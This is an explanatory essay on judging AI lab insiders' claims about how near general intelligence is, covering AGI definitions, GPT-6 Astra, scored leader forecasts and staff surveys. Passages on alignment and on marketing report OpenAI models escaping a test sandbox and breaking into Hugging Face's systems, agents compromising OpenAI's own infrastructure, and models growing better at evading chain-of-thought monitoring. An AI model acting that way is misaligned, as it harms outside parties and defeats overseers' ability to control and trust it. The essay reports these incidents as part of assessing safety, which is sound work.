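# What AI lab insiders say about how close general intelligence is, how they raise safety concerns, and how to weigh their accounts

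## Who the insiders are and what they can know

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. An insider is anyone who has non-public knowledge of such a company through current or past work, such as an executive, researcher, safety employee or board member. Insiders speak publicly about how soon AI will match people at most mental work and whether their employers are building it safely. They disagree on both, and outsiders have trouble checking their claims because much of the evidence stays inside the companies.

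The most important part of that evidence comes from models the public cannot use. A lab trains and tests a model, and often uses it internally, before releasing it, sometimes with certain abilities held back. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after slowing the launch for more safety testing, and kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* says OpenAI revealed five days later that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. So OpenAI almost certainly already had a better model when it released Astra, and some employees may have known about it for weeks before the public did.

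That head start is the reason to listen to insiders, but their accounts may be skewed in either direction. Company leaders have the best view of next-generation systems, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, but they also chose this work because they were optimistic about it, and they have funds to raise. On the other hand, an employee under a confidentiality agreement, or an executive wary of regulators, may tell the public less than they know.

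### Three definitions of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Lab leaders use the term for different things, so two of them can give the same date for AGI while predicting different events.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition and still be very bad at some things, as long as it outperformed humans at more than half of the work that people pay for. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) misquotes the definition as "all" economically valuable work, which a system would fail to meet if people still did better in a single trade. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the phrase "economically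 valuable" already contains a value judgement. The Decoder, relaying a report by The Information, described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI also had to be able to earn early investors around $100 billion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since said that contracts no longer depend on the term. M.G. Siegler reported that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the press briefing for Astra.

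Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defines "powerful AI" in detail in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The model must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It must have every interface that a person working remotely has, and use them with more skill than the most capable humans. It must carry out tasks that take days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when a good employee would. It does not need a body. The computers that trained the model must also be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate jobs or together, so a single brilliant system that was too expensive to copy would not qualify. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

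Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, sets the strictest test for general intelligence, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, he complained that current systems still sometimes failed at simple maths problems (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). He proposes the Einstein test, in which a system is trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). A system could fail this test even if it outperformed every living accountant and programmer.

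### Astra against the definitions

GPT-6 Astra shows how far apart the definitions are. Brockman ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Franzen (2026) tied the announcement to the charter's wording in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. There is a decent case for Brockman's claim. Astra operates ordinary software much as a person does, and in OpenAI's demonstrations it laid out a circuit board and drafted a tax return. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

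None of this measures economically valuable work directly. OpenAI has a benchmark for that, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials omitted it. The charter also makes no exception for physical work. So Astra meets OpenAI's definition as OpenAI interprets it, and a fair-minded outsider could accept that interpretation for work done at a computer.

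Astra falls short of AGI by Hassabis's standard, since in October, seven weeks after the launch, he still put AGI two to three years away. His verdict is a judgement about originality, because no one can give Astra the Einstein test itself. Its training data are presumably full of relativity, so somebody would have to train a new model from scratch on old texts. Mentat's *The Einstein test* reports that he had said in May that current systems "clearly can't" pass a version with a 1905 cut-off. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI when the field had little support, reached a similar view after using Astra. He told George Musser for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

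Solving Navier–Stokes, the Millennium Prize problem of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, is creative work by any ordinary standard. But a different system found the proof, and Astra only formalized and checked it, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) rightly emphasizes. Hassabis has also long wanted systems that can do more than prove existing conjectures. In remarks quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he said they should also invent their own, and asked whether a machine that plays Go could have invented Go. The proof is progress toward what he describes, but it settles an existing problem and doesn't show that a system can come up with such problems itself.

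Amodei's specification is harder to apply. OpenAI's models have the interfaces it lists and much of the mathematical ability. They fall short on independence. The specification includes working independently on tasks that take weeks, but Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours.

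When one insider says AGI has arrived and another says it is years away, neither necessarily knows something the other doesn't. They may agree about every test result but define AGI differently.

### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in virtually every field. People often confuse it with AGI, although how many things an AI can do is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could be asked for almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president and so also an insider, told Musser that AGI therefore arrived with those early models, and that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence. By his definition, the forecasts all put AGI's arrival too late.

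Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces its successors, and it can begin long before anyone agrees that AGI exists. OpenAI's figures give an idea of how this looks in practice. Fortune reported that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, and that several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now handled much of that work. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers handed to agents.

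In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) warns about the speed of AI progress. Based on "internal results", he strongly expects that the present pace could continue into recursive self-improvement. He adds that AI can become very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match all of them. On that view, whether Astra counts as AGI has little bearing on risk.

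### Alignment and the reading of a model's reasoning

Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the intentions and values its developers want it to have. Developers train a model by repeating a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they only partly understand how the resulting system works. They then have to find out whether the behaviour they rewarded in training carries over to situations that training didn't cover. Sometimes it doesn't, as in an incident disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki notes that the models respected one boundary, against manipulating people, but ignored the spirit of others.

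OpenAI's main way of checking its models is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. If training never grades this reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in it, and a person or another program can look for one. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and tools, which the company does have to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than the company would like in tests of whether it could evade oversight, though the model still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require.

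### What each kind of insider can observe

Executives see strategy, money, computing contracts and dealings with governments, but most of them see research only in summary. The US government reviewed Astra before its release, and Forlini reported that when reporters pressed Brockman on how the review worked, he declined to elaborate, saying "I just don't want to misstate anything". He may have been being discreet, or he may not have known the details, and a listener can't tell which. Job titles are an imperfect guide to what someone knows, though. Amodei runs a company, but he was also among the first to document the scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computing power.

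Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict enormous quantities of text. A researcher on that team can see whether a new run is beating the last one well before there is a product, so hardly anyone has better evidence of how fast capabilities are growing. But the same researcher may know little about why management picked a release date or how the finished model behaves, since later training changes its behavior. Even senior leaders have incomplete knowledge. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments, says their results sometimes surprise the company, and finds it increasingly difficult to tell exactly how capable the systems are.

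Safety employees see evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. They can have the transcripts when the public gets only a sentence about a decline in monitorability. But they often cannot see whether the leadership has understood the result or plans to act on it.

A board member has more formal power than any of these people but usually observes less directly. Directors know what management reports to them. They can demand more information, but they first have to suspect that it exists.

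A former employee's technical knowledge goes out of date fastest. Someone who left OpenAI knowing only GPT-5.6 Sol would remember a model that scored 7.8% on puzzles where its successor scored 62.7%. Their memories of how a manager responded to an objection, or what a contract required them to sign, stay accurate for much longer, although the managers and contracts may since have changed.

### Three questions that news coverage runs together

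An insider can make claims about how near general intelligence is, how dangerous it would be, and whether their company is behaving responsibly, all in a single statement. For example, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic in September 2026, wrote of OpenAI and his own employer: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him in public. Axios reported the two as allies, and they agree about the danger but not about Anthropic's conduct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he believed the company was "trying its best", whereas Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly.

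Staff have a real advantage in judging how close general intelligence is, once the term is clearly defined, because the answer depends largely on training results and trends. Danger depends partly on alignment research, which staff know well, and partly on governments, criminals and the state of the world's computer security, about which a lab employee may know no more than an attentive outsider. Judging a company's conduct requires finding out what it knew, what it had promised and what it then did, including in departments a researcher never deals with. An insider's position also matters. Sarah Friar, whom OpenAI hired as finance chief in 2024, called Astra the world's most "aligned" model in *The Work Now Within Reach*, two days after Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Both can be true, since the best model available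 may still not be good enough, but someone who read only Friar's post would not learn of Pachocki's concern.

Few people have better evidence than Pachocki about how quickly OpenAI's models are improving. He is badly placed to judge whether OpenAI behaves responsibly, because he directs the research programme he would be assessing and may not see the rest of the company's conduct clearly. In his essay he calls for mandatory safety standards, which third-party auditors might enforce. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember and critic of the industry, answered the labs' calls for restraint by pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Bores has no access to OpenAI's training runs, but he didn't need it to assess the company's conduct, because legislators can see its lobbying.

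## Reading and scoring lab leaders' forecasts

Outsiders can eventually check a forecast, unlike most insider claims, because the predicted date arrives. But most forecasts reach the public as a headline with a year in it, and by that year few people remember exactly what the speaker said would happen. Anyone who wants to score a forecast therefore needs to record exactly what it predicts beforehand.

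### Writing a forecast down

A useful record of a forecast starts with the milestone in the speaker's own words, followed by the date, the probability, any conditions the speaker attached, the position the speaker held at the time, and the audience. It is then best to decide what would count as failure before the forecast date arrives, because afterwards it is easy to choose a test that gives the answer one was hoping for.

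In an August 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that in "two or three years" a model "could" seem like a generally well-educated human to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. People often repeat this as a forecast of AGI, which is not the milestone he described. His window ran from August 2025 to August 2026. He gave no probability, and his forecast assumed that neither the industry nor governments would slow development for safety reasons. He was speaking to a largely technical audience. The forecast would fail if the best model in August 2026 still came across as less than well educated within an hour of conversation.

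Amodei was probably right by that test. But nobody had agreed beforehand who would conduct the conversation, and an examiner who spent the hour on unfamiliar puzzles would have been harder to satisfy than one who asked about history. Someone who had forecast "AGI by 2026" instead would now be arguing about whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI.

People tend to drop the hedges when they repeat a forecast. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic cited the essay when it announced its recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan, but wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The change may have been sincere, since Amodei had grown more confident in the meantime, but it also helped Anthropic's case for quick government action on chip exports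 and energy supply.

The milestone can change in the same way. In March 2025, journalists reported that Demis Hassabis had predicted AGI in five to ten years. He had told reporters in London that many of the missing capabilities would start to appear over that period, and that the field would start moving towards AGI. This is a weaker claim, so someone scoring the headline in 2035 could mark him wrong for something he didn't say.

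### The record since 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is hard to score because he rarely ties AGI to a date. In *Reflections*, a blog post of January 2025, he wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". That is a claim about method, so no event in a given year could have shown it to be false. In December 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, on the Big Technology podcast, that AGI had gone "whooshing by" without changing the world very much. He suggested defining superintelligence instead, as a system that would do a better job than any person of being US president or running a major company. Within a year he had gone from saying OpenAI knew how to build AGI to suggesting it might already have done so, and no one could have marked either claim right or wrong.

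Altman does better with narrower claims. In *Reflections*, he also suggested that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" in 2025 and noticeably change what companies produce. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that people still found agents too unreliable to use in October 2025. In December, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, tens of thousands of programmers began handing them whole projects. Altman was right about programmers, though only in the last weeks of the year, and too early for nearly everyone else. In another post, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that could figure out novel insights. That forecast came true. By July 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and the Navier–Stokes proof followed in September.

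In an October 2025 livestream, Altman also announced OpenAI's targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

Amodei makes more checkable forecasts than any other lab leader, and some have embarrassed him. The best known is from March 2025, when he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). At Davos in January 2026, he said the industry was perhaps six to twelve months from AI handling most of software engineering (Fortune, 2026).

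The following month he returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast and gave probabilities. He put 90% on a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within ten years and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one to three. He also told the host, Dwarkesh Patel, that progress since 2023 had gone about as he expected, plus or minus a year or two, which is a wide margin for someone whose forecasts often look two or three years ahead.

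Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away, which means 2028 to 2030. In October 2026 he estimated two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. The later window falls inside the earlier one, so he has not pushed the date back. A few months before the January interview he had talked of ten years, so he changed his mind around the end of 2024, when models trained to reason step by step began to do well on hard science questions.

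Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has the worst record of the group. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human "next year", or within two years. At Davos in January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. By moving the date, he conceded that it hadn't happened in 2025. The earlier date is less than four weeks away, but he offered it only as a possibility, and he hasn't specified what the AI must be smarter at. He could already argue that he was right about certain kinds of mathematics, but if he meant everything a clever person can do, his forecast can't be marked wrong until the end of 2027.

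Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company he co-founded. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he estimated that a system that learns as well as a human does and then surpasses us was five to twenty years away. That forecast can't be shown to be wrong before 2045 unless the system arrives before 2030. He has no product to promote, but he does have an interest in a long timeline, because his company asks investors to fund research instead of sales.

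| Speaker | When and where | Milestone | Due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Aug 2023, Dwarkesh Podcast | Seems well educated for an hour | "Could", Aug 2025–Aug 2026 | Probably met; no agreed test |
| Musk | Apr 2024, to Tangen | Smarter than the smartest human | "Probably" 2025, or within two years | Missed; Musk moved the date |
| Altman | Jan 2025, *Reflections* | Agents join the workforce | "May", 2025 | Met late in the year, mainly in programming |
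| Hassabis | Jan 2025, Big Technology | AGI | "Probably" 2028–2030 | Open |
| Anthropic | Mar 2025, to the White House | Powerful AI | "Expect", late 2026–early 2027 | Open |
| Amodei | Mar 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | AI writes 90% of code | "I think", June–Sept 2025 | Missed |
| Altman | June 2025, *The Gentle Singularity* | Systems find novel insights | "Likely", 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI | Oct 2025, livestream | Automated research intern | Target, Sept 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own measurements |
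| Sutskever | Nov 2025, Dwarkesh Podcast | Learns as well as a human | 2030–2045 | Open |
| Musk | Jan 2026, Davos | Smarter than any human | "Might", end of 2026; 2027 at the latest | Open |
| Amodei | Jan 2026, Davos | AI handles most software engineering | "May", July 2026–Jan 2027 | Open |
| Amodei | Feb 2026, to Patel | Country of geniuses | About 50% by 2027–2029; 90% by 2036 | Open |
| Hassabis | Oct 2026 | AGI | Late 2028–late 2029 | Open |

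### What leaders said when Astra appeared

In September 2026 the discussion shifted from when AGI would arrive to whether it already had. Reports of Greg Brockman's remarks at the Astra briefing differed. Axios reported that he said AGI "might be about this model" and left users to decide. Forlini quotes him as finding it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a New Stack report cited in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), Brockman told reporters that Astra qualifies as AGI.

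The direct quotations support a heavily hedged personal opinion, not a formal declaration by OpenAI. Brockman also admitted that his earlier forecast of AGI coming in one big moment had failed, and he now thinks it came in bits and pieces.

The day before the launch, Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". Six days later the company revealed the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. That counts in his favour, but he had very likely already seen the model's results, in which case he was disclosing what he knew rather than forecasting. Such statements are among the most useful that insiders make, but they are almost no evidence of how well the speaker can predict 2030.

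Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went further than anyone at OpenAI and announced that "AGI has arrived". Huang isn't a lab insider, and his company makes the chips. Kanchwala, in *'AGI Has Arrived'*, reported that Huang's post on X cited the Nvidia hardware behind Astra. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, gives the figures as more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell processors, with 400,000 more coming. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already declared AGI once in 2026, based on the popularity of AI agents. It is difficult to learn much from his announcement when he has made it twice in one year.

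### The Brier score

When a forecast comes with a probability, there is a standard way to grade it. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract it from the probability, and square the result:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.8² = 0.64, while someone who gave it 30% scores 0.3² = 0.09. If the event does happen, the first forecaster scores 0.04 and the second 0.49. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so anyone who averages worse than 0.25 over many questions would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

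Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards honesty. Suppose a lab leader privately believes a milestone has a 30% chance but announces 80% because it sounds better. Their expected score is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.46. Announcing 30% would lower it to 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Exaggerating therefore gives them a worse expected score, at least if someone is scoring their forecasts.

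Lab leaders mostly forecast in words, while outside forecasting panels routinely give numbers. A scorer has to turn the leaders' words into probabilities, and the score depends on the probability chosen. If Amodei's "I think we will be there" on code means 80%, he scores 0.64, but if it means 60%, he scores 0.36. Musk's "probably" for 2025, read as 70%, gives 0.49, and Altman's "likely" for novel insights, read as 75%, gives about 0.06. These scores are illustrations, not a ranking, because none of the three men agreed to those probabilities.

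Even when a forecast includes real numbers, one result is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Amodei's even odds on a "country of geniuses" by early 2029 will score 0.25 whatever happens. His 90% odds of one by 2036 will score either 0.01 or 0.81, which is far more informative, but that result is ten years away. The forecasts also aren't independent. Most of them assume that models will keep improving as developers add computing power, so a leader who is right about that may get five forecasts right for the same reason.

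Another problem with using the score on timelines is that a forecast scores the same whether the milestone arrives a month late or never. Those errors are very different for someone deciding how urgently to prepare, so it is worth recording how late the milestone was as well as whether the forecaster missed.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei's March 2025 forecast is the clearest example of a dated claim whose deadline has passed. He predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve, so the outer deadlines were 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026. He didn't specify whose code he meant, but the natural reading is everybody's, and journalists read it that way. Fore (2025) reported that week, in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, that other executives disagreed about the timing. Arvind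 Krishna, who runs IBM, put the share at 20 to 30%.

Several people have since graded the forecast, using different tests. Just after the six months ended, a columnist at The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, which gave it an "F". The grade was fair, but a chatbot has no special knowledge of how much code programmers worldwide are writing by hand.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, is a more serious attempt. Redwood gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by testing the forecast against Anthropic alone, a month after the deadline. By then Amodei had in effect told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast had come true at Anthropic, but Redwood concluded that it hadn't.

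Later assessments of the forecast are more favorable. A blogger had put it in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. Instead, in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he concluded that Amodei's main error was oversimplifying. By then, according to Fortune, Boris Cherny of Anthropic had said that AI wrote all of his code and "pretty much 100%" of the company's. He said he had submitted 22 changes one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. But when 80,000 Hours reviewed the evidence in July 2026, the figure it had from Anthropic was 80%.

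The reported share was nearly 100% in January and 80% by the summer, probably because people were counting different things. An engineer's impression of colleagues' habits can differ from a count of lines, and the count itself depends on whether it includes scripts that never reach the finished product. If 80% is more accurate, even Anthropic had not reached 90% nine months after the forecast's outer deadline.

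The 90% forecast was wrong for the world as a whole and, on the best evidence, for Anthropic, the company Amodei runs. The "essentially all" part can't be proved wrong, because he only said it might happen. Still, he was much closer to the truth about Anthropic than a sceptic who expected AI to write a quarter of its code. Someone who had planned on his forecast but allowed an extra year would have been reasonably well prepared.

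If the forecast had come true, it would also have meant less than it seemed to in March 2025. 80,000 Hours points out that as AI takes over coding, staff spend less and less of their time on it, and the work that remains may be messier and much slower to automate. Amodei's Davos forecast is more ambitious because it covers most of software engineering, including deciding what to build and finding out why it broke. That forecast can be checked in January 2027.

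### The research intern

OpenAI appears to have met its target of an automated research intern by September 2026, since the company announced on 6 September that it had done so. When Altman set the goal, he warned that OpenAI might totally fail at it, so it was not designed to be easy.

OpenAI, however, made this judgement itself, based on its own measurements. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) counts a system as an intern if people can direct it through clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

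These numbers measure use. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs all night and produces nothing still adds to the total. OpenAI is fairly open about this and warns that overall research progress probably won't keep pace with such numbers.

Success rates are more relevant. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, wherever it could establish a true outcome. By its judgments, success generally rose between January and July. The frequent human interventions on longer tasks don't disqualify the system, since interns need supervision too. But the definition includes tasks that take a few days, and an outsider would want to see the success rate for those before calling the target met. The text of the announcement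 doesn't give one.

A fair entry in the ledger would be "met on the company's definition, by the company's measurements, with no outside judge". The result is still impressive, and a sceptic who had predicted in October 2025 that OpenAI's researchers would hardly be using agents a year later would have been badly wrong. But OpenAI had set a target without giving a probability, and it could put as much money and computing power behind that target as it liked. Meeting it is better evidence of the company's ability to plan a year ahead than of its ability to predict when AGI will arrive.

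Someone should write down a stricter test for the next target now. In 2025 Harvey understood the automated researcher to be an AI that could handle entire research projects autonomously. OpenAI now describes the system it wants by March 2028 as one "that can work under human supervision". Those descriptions are compatible, but the second is easier to satisfy. One reasonable test would count the target as missed if people still have to choose the experiments and rescue most of the long projects in March 2028.

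### Are the forecasts marketing?

The obvious objection to these forecasts is that lab leaders have a large financial incentive to make them. Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term, which OpenAI might as well use to its advantage. Investors will pay more for a company if they believe it is about to automate most work. GeekWire reported that in February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money.

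For years there was also a more specific motive, because contract terms depended on the word "AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the main contract from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too loose to settle a dispute over so much money, which helps explain why a later test for AGI was based on profits of around $100 billion.

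Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, OpenAI could declare AGI, but an independent expert panel had to verify the claim. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell access to the models through its cloud, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. So OpenAI had a strong financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had an equally strong reason to object.

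On 27 April 2026 the two companies removed the trigger. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and OpenAI describes them as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

The newsletter Tech Trenches notes that Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" came 129 days later, and argues that OpenAI's talk of AGI followed its financial interests. The timing fits that theory poorly, because if OpenAI said whatever paid best, it should have declared AGI before April, while a declaration could still have released it from the revenue share. It never did, even in December 2025, when Altman mused publicly that AGI had already gone by.

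A better explanation is that, while the clause was in force, experts would have examined any declaration and Microsoft would have fought it. By September, Brockman could say what he liked without facing either consequence. That makes his remark weaker evidence, but the contract is no reason to think he was lying.

Similarly, $35 billion of the $50 billion that Amazon pledged to OpenAI in February 2026 depended on conditions. The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* suggested what they might be. The securities filings that GeekWire examined confirm that Amazon would have had to pay if OpenAI either listed on the stock market or met another milestone, which the companies redacted. Altman told CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", and GeekWire took this as a sign that the redacted milestone wasn't AGI. That doesn't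 quite follow, because a deal could pay out when AGI is reached without stopping then.

Amazon had paid its full $50 billion investment by 31 July, as PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reported, although OpenAI had not gone public. The Chinese business reporter 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, relays the Financial Times's account that neither condition had been met, and that Amazon agreed to pay in full after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft. By the time Astra appeared, neither of these contracts rewarded OpenAI for claiming AGI. OpenAI still had ordinary reasons to claim it, namely to impress customers, attract recruits and prepare for the listing that Altman has said he is open to.

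The record of forecasts gives the marketing objection some support. Musk's missed forecast and Amodei's missed forecast about code were both too early, and no forecast in the table has yet proved too late. We would expect this pattern from people with something to sell, but also from sincere optimists. Forecasts that are too late are also harder to identify, because a forecast of AGI in ten years can only prove too cautious once AGI arrives, and people disagree about whether it has.

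The timing of a forecast also doesn't settle whether fundraising or technical progress prompted it. Altman announced his confidence about building AGI in January 2025, a couple of weeks before OpenAI unveiled Stargate, a data-centre project that needed hundreds of billions of dollars. A couple of weeks before his announcement, OpenAI had shown results from o3, a reasoning model that did far better than its predecessors on difficult science and mathematics. The need for investment and the o3 results could each explain his confidence, and both may have contributed.

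Lab leaders' statements are more telling when they include things a pure salesman would leave out. In the announcement celebrating the research intern, OpenAI also admitted that it doesn't yet know how to carry AI-run research all the way safely. It disclosed that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure in July, which led it to pause some training for two weeks. In his essay published the same day, Jakub Pachocki argued against moving ahead at full speed.

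Vague talk of world-changing risk can serve as advertising, as cynics argue, because a product that might escape human control sounds very powerful. That explanation is less convincing when a company admits that agents broke into its own systems, since such details put off corporate customers and attract regulators.

A lab's spending offers another check on its leader's forecasts. In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy all the computing power it could if he thought a country of geniuses might be a year or two away. Amodei answered that a company buying on that scale could go bankrupt if the revenue came even a year late. That caution is compatible with believing his forecast, because he had given even odds on one to three years, and nobody sensible would risk a company on even odds. His spending fits the probabilities he gave Patel much better than it fits Anthropic's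 unqualified statement to the White House that it expected powerful AI by early 2027.

The marketing objection therefore justifies moving a leader's dates back somewhat, but not ignoring them. How far back depends on the kind of claim. Leaders' forecasts about work inside their own companies over the next year or so have mostly come true, or come close to it within another year. There is no comparable record for broad claims about AGI or machines smarter than any human, apart from Musk's bad one.

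## Comparing lab staff with outside forecasters and measurements

Lab leaders are few, and they choose when to speak. Researchers can survey a lab's much larger staff and ask people outside the company the same question, as Anthropic did in August 2026. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff who replied expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

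So insiders, at least at this company, expect more from AI than the public does, though it is harder to say how much more. We can't tell from a survey which group is right.

### What the surveys asked, and of whom

박정환 (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, describes how Anthropic gathered the answers. The company polled its staff from 9 to 12 August and received 1,334 replies, from every department. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 US adults from 11 to 23 August. They came from an online panel that people volunteer to join, and Morning Consult weighted their answers to match the adult population by age, sex, race, education, region and income.

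Both groups saw a list of eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and said when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI that way. All the staff and half of the US adults answered for 2030, and the other half of the adults answered for 2027.

The response rate has to be estimated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, puts Anthropic's workforce at more than 3,500 in October, so roughly 38% of staff replied, or slightly more if the company was smaller in August. Nearly 2,200 people didn't. If all of them would have answered no, the company-wide figure would be about 35%, which is lower than the public's. That is implausible, but it shows how much the result depends on the people who didn't reply.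 If 57% of them share the expectation, which is a more reasonable assumption, the company-wide figure is 70%.

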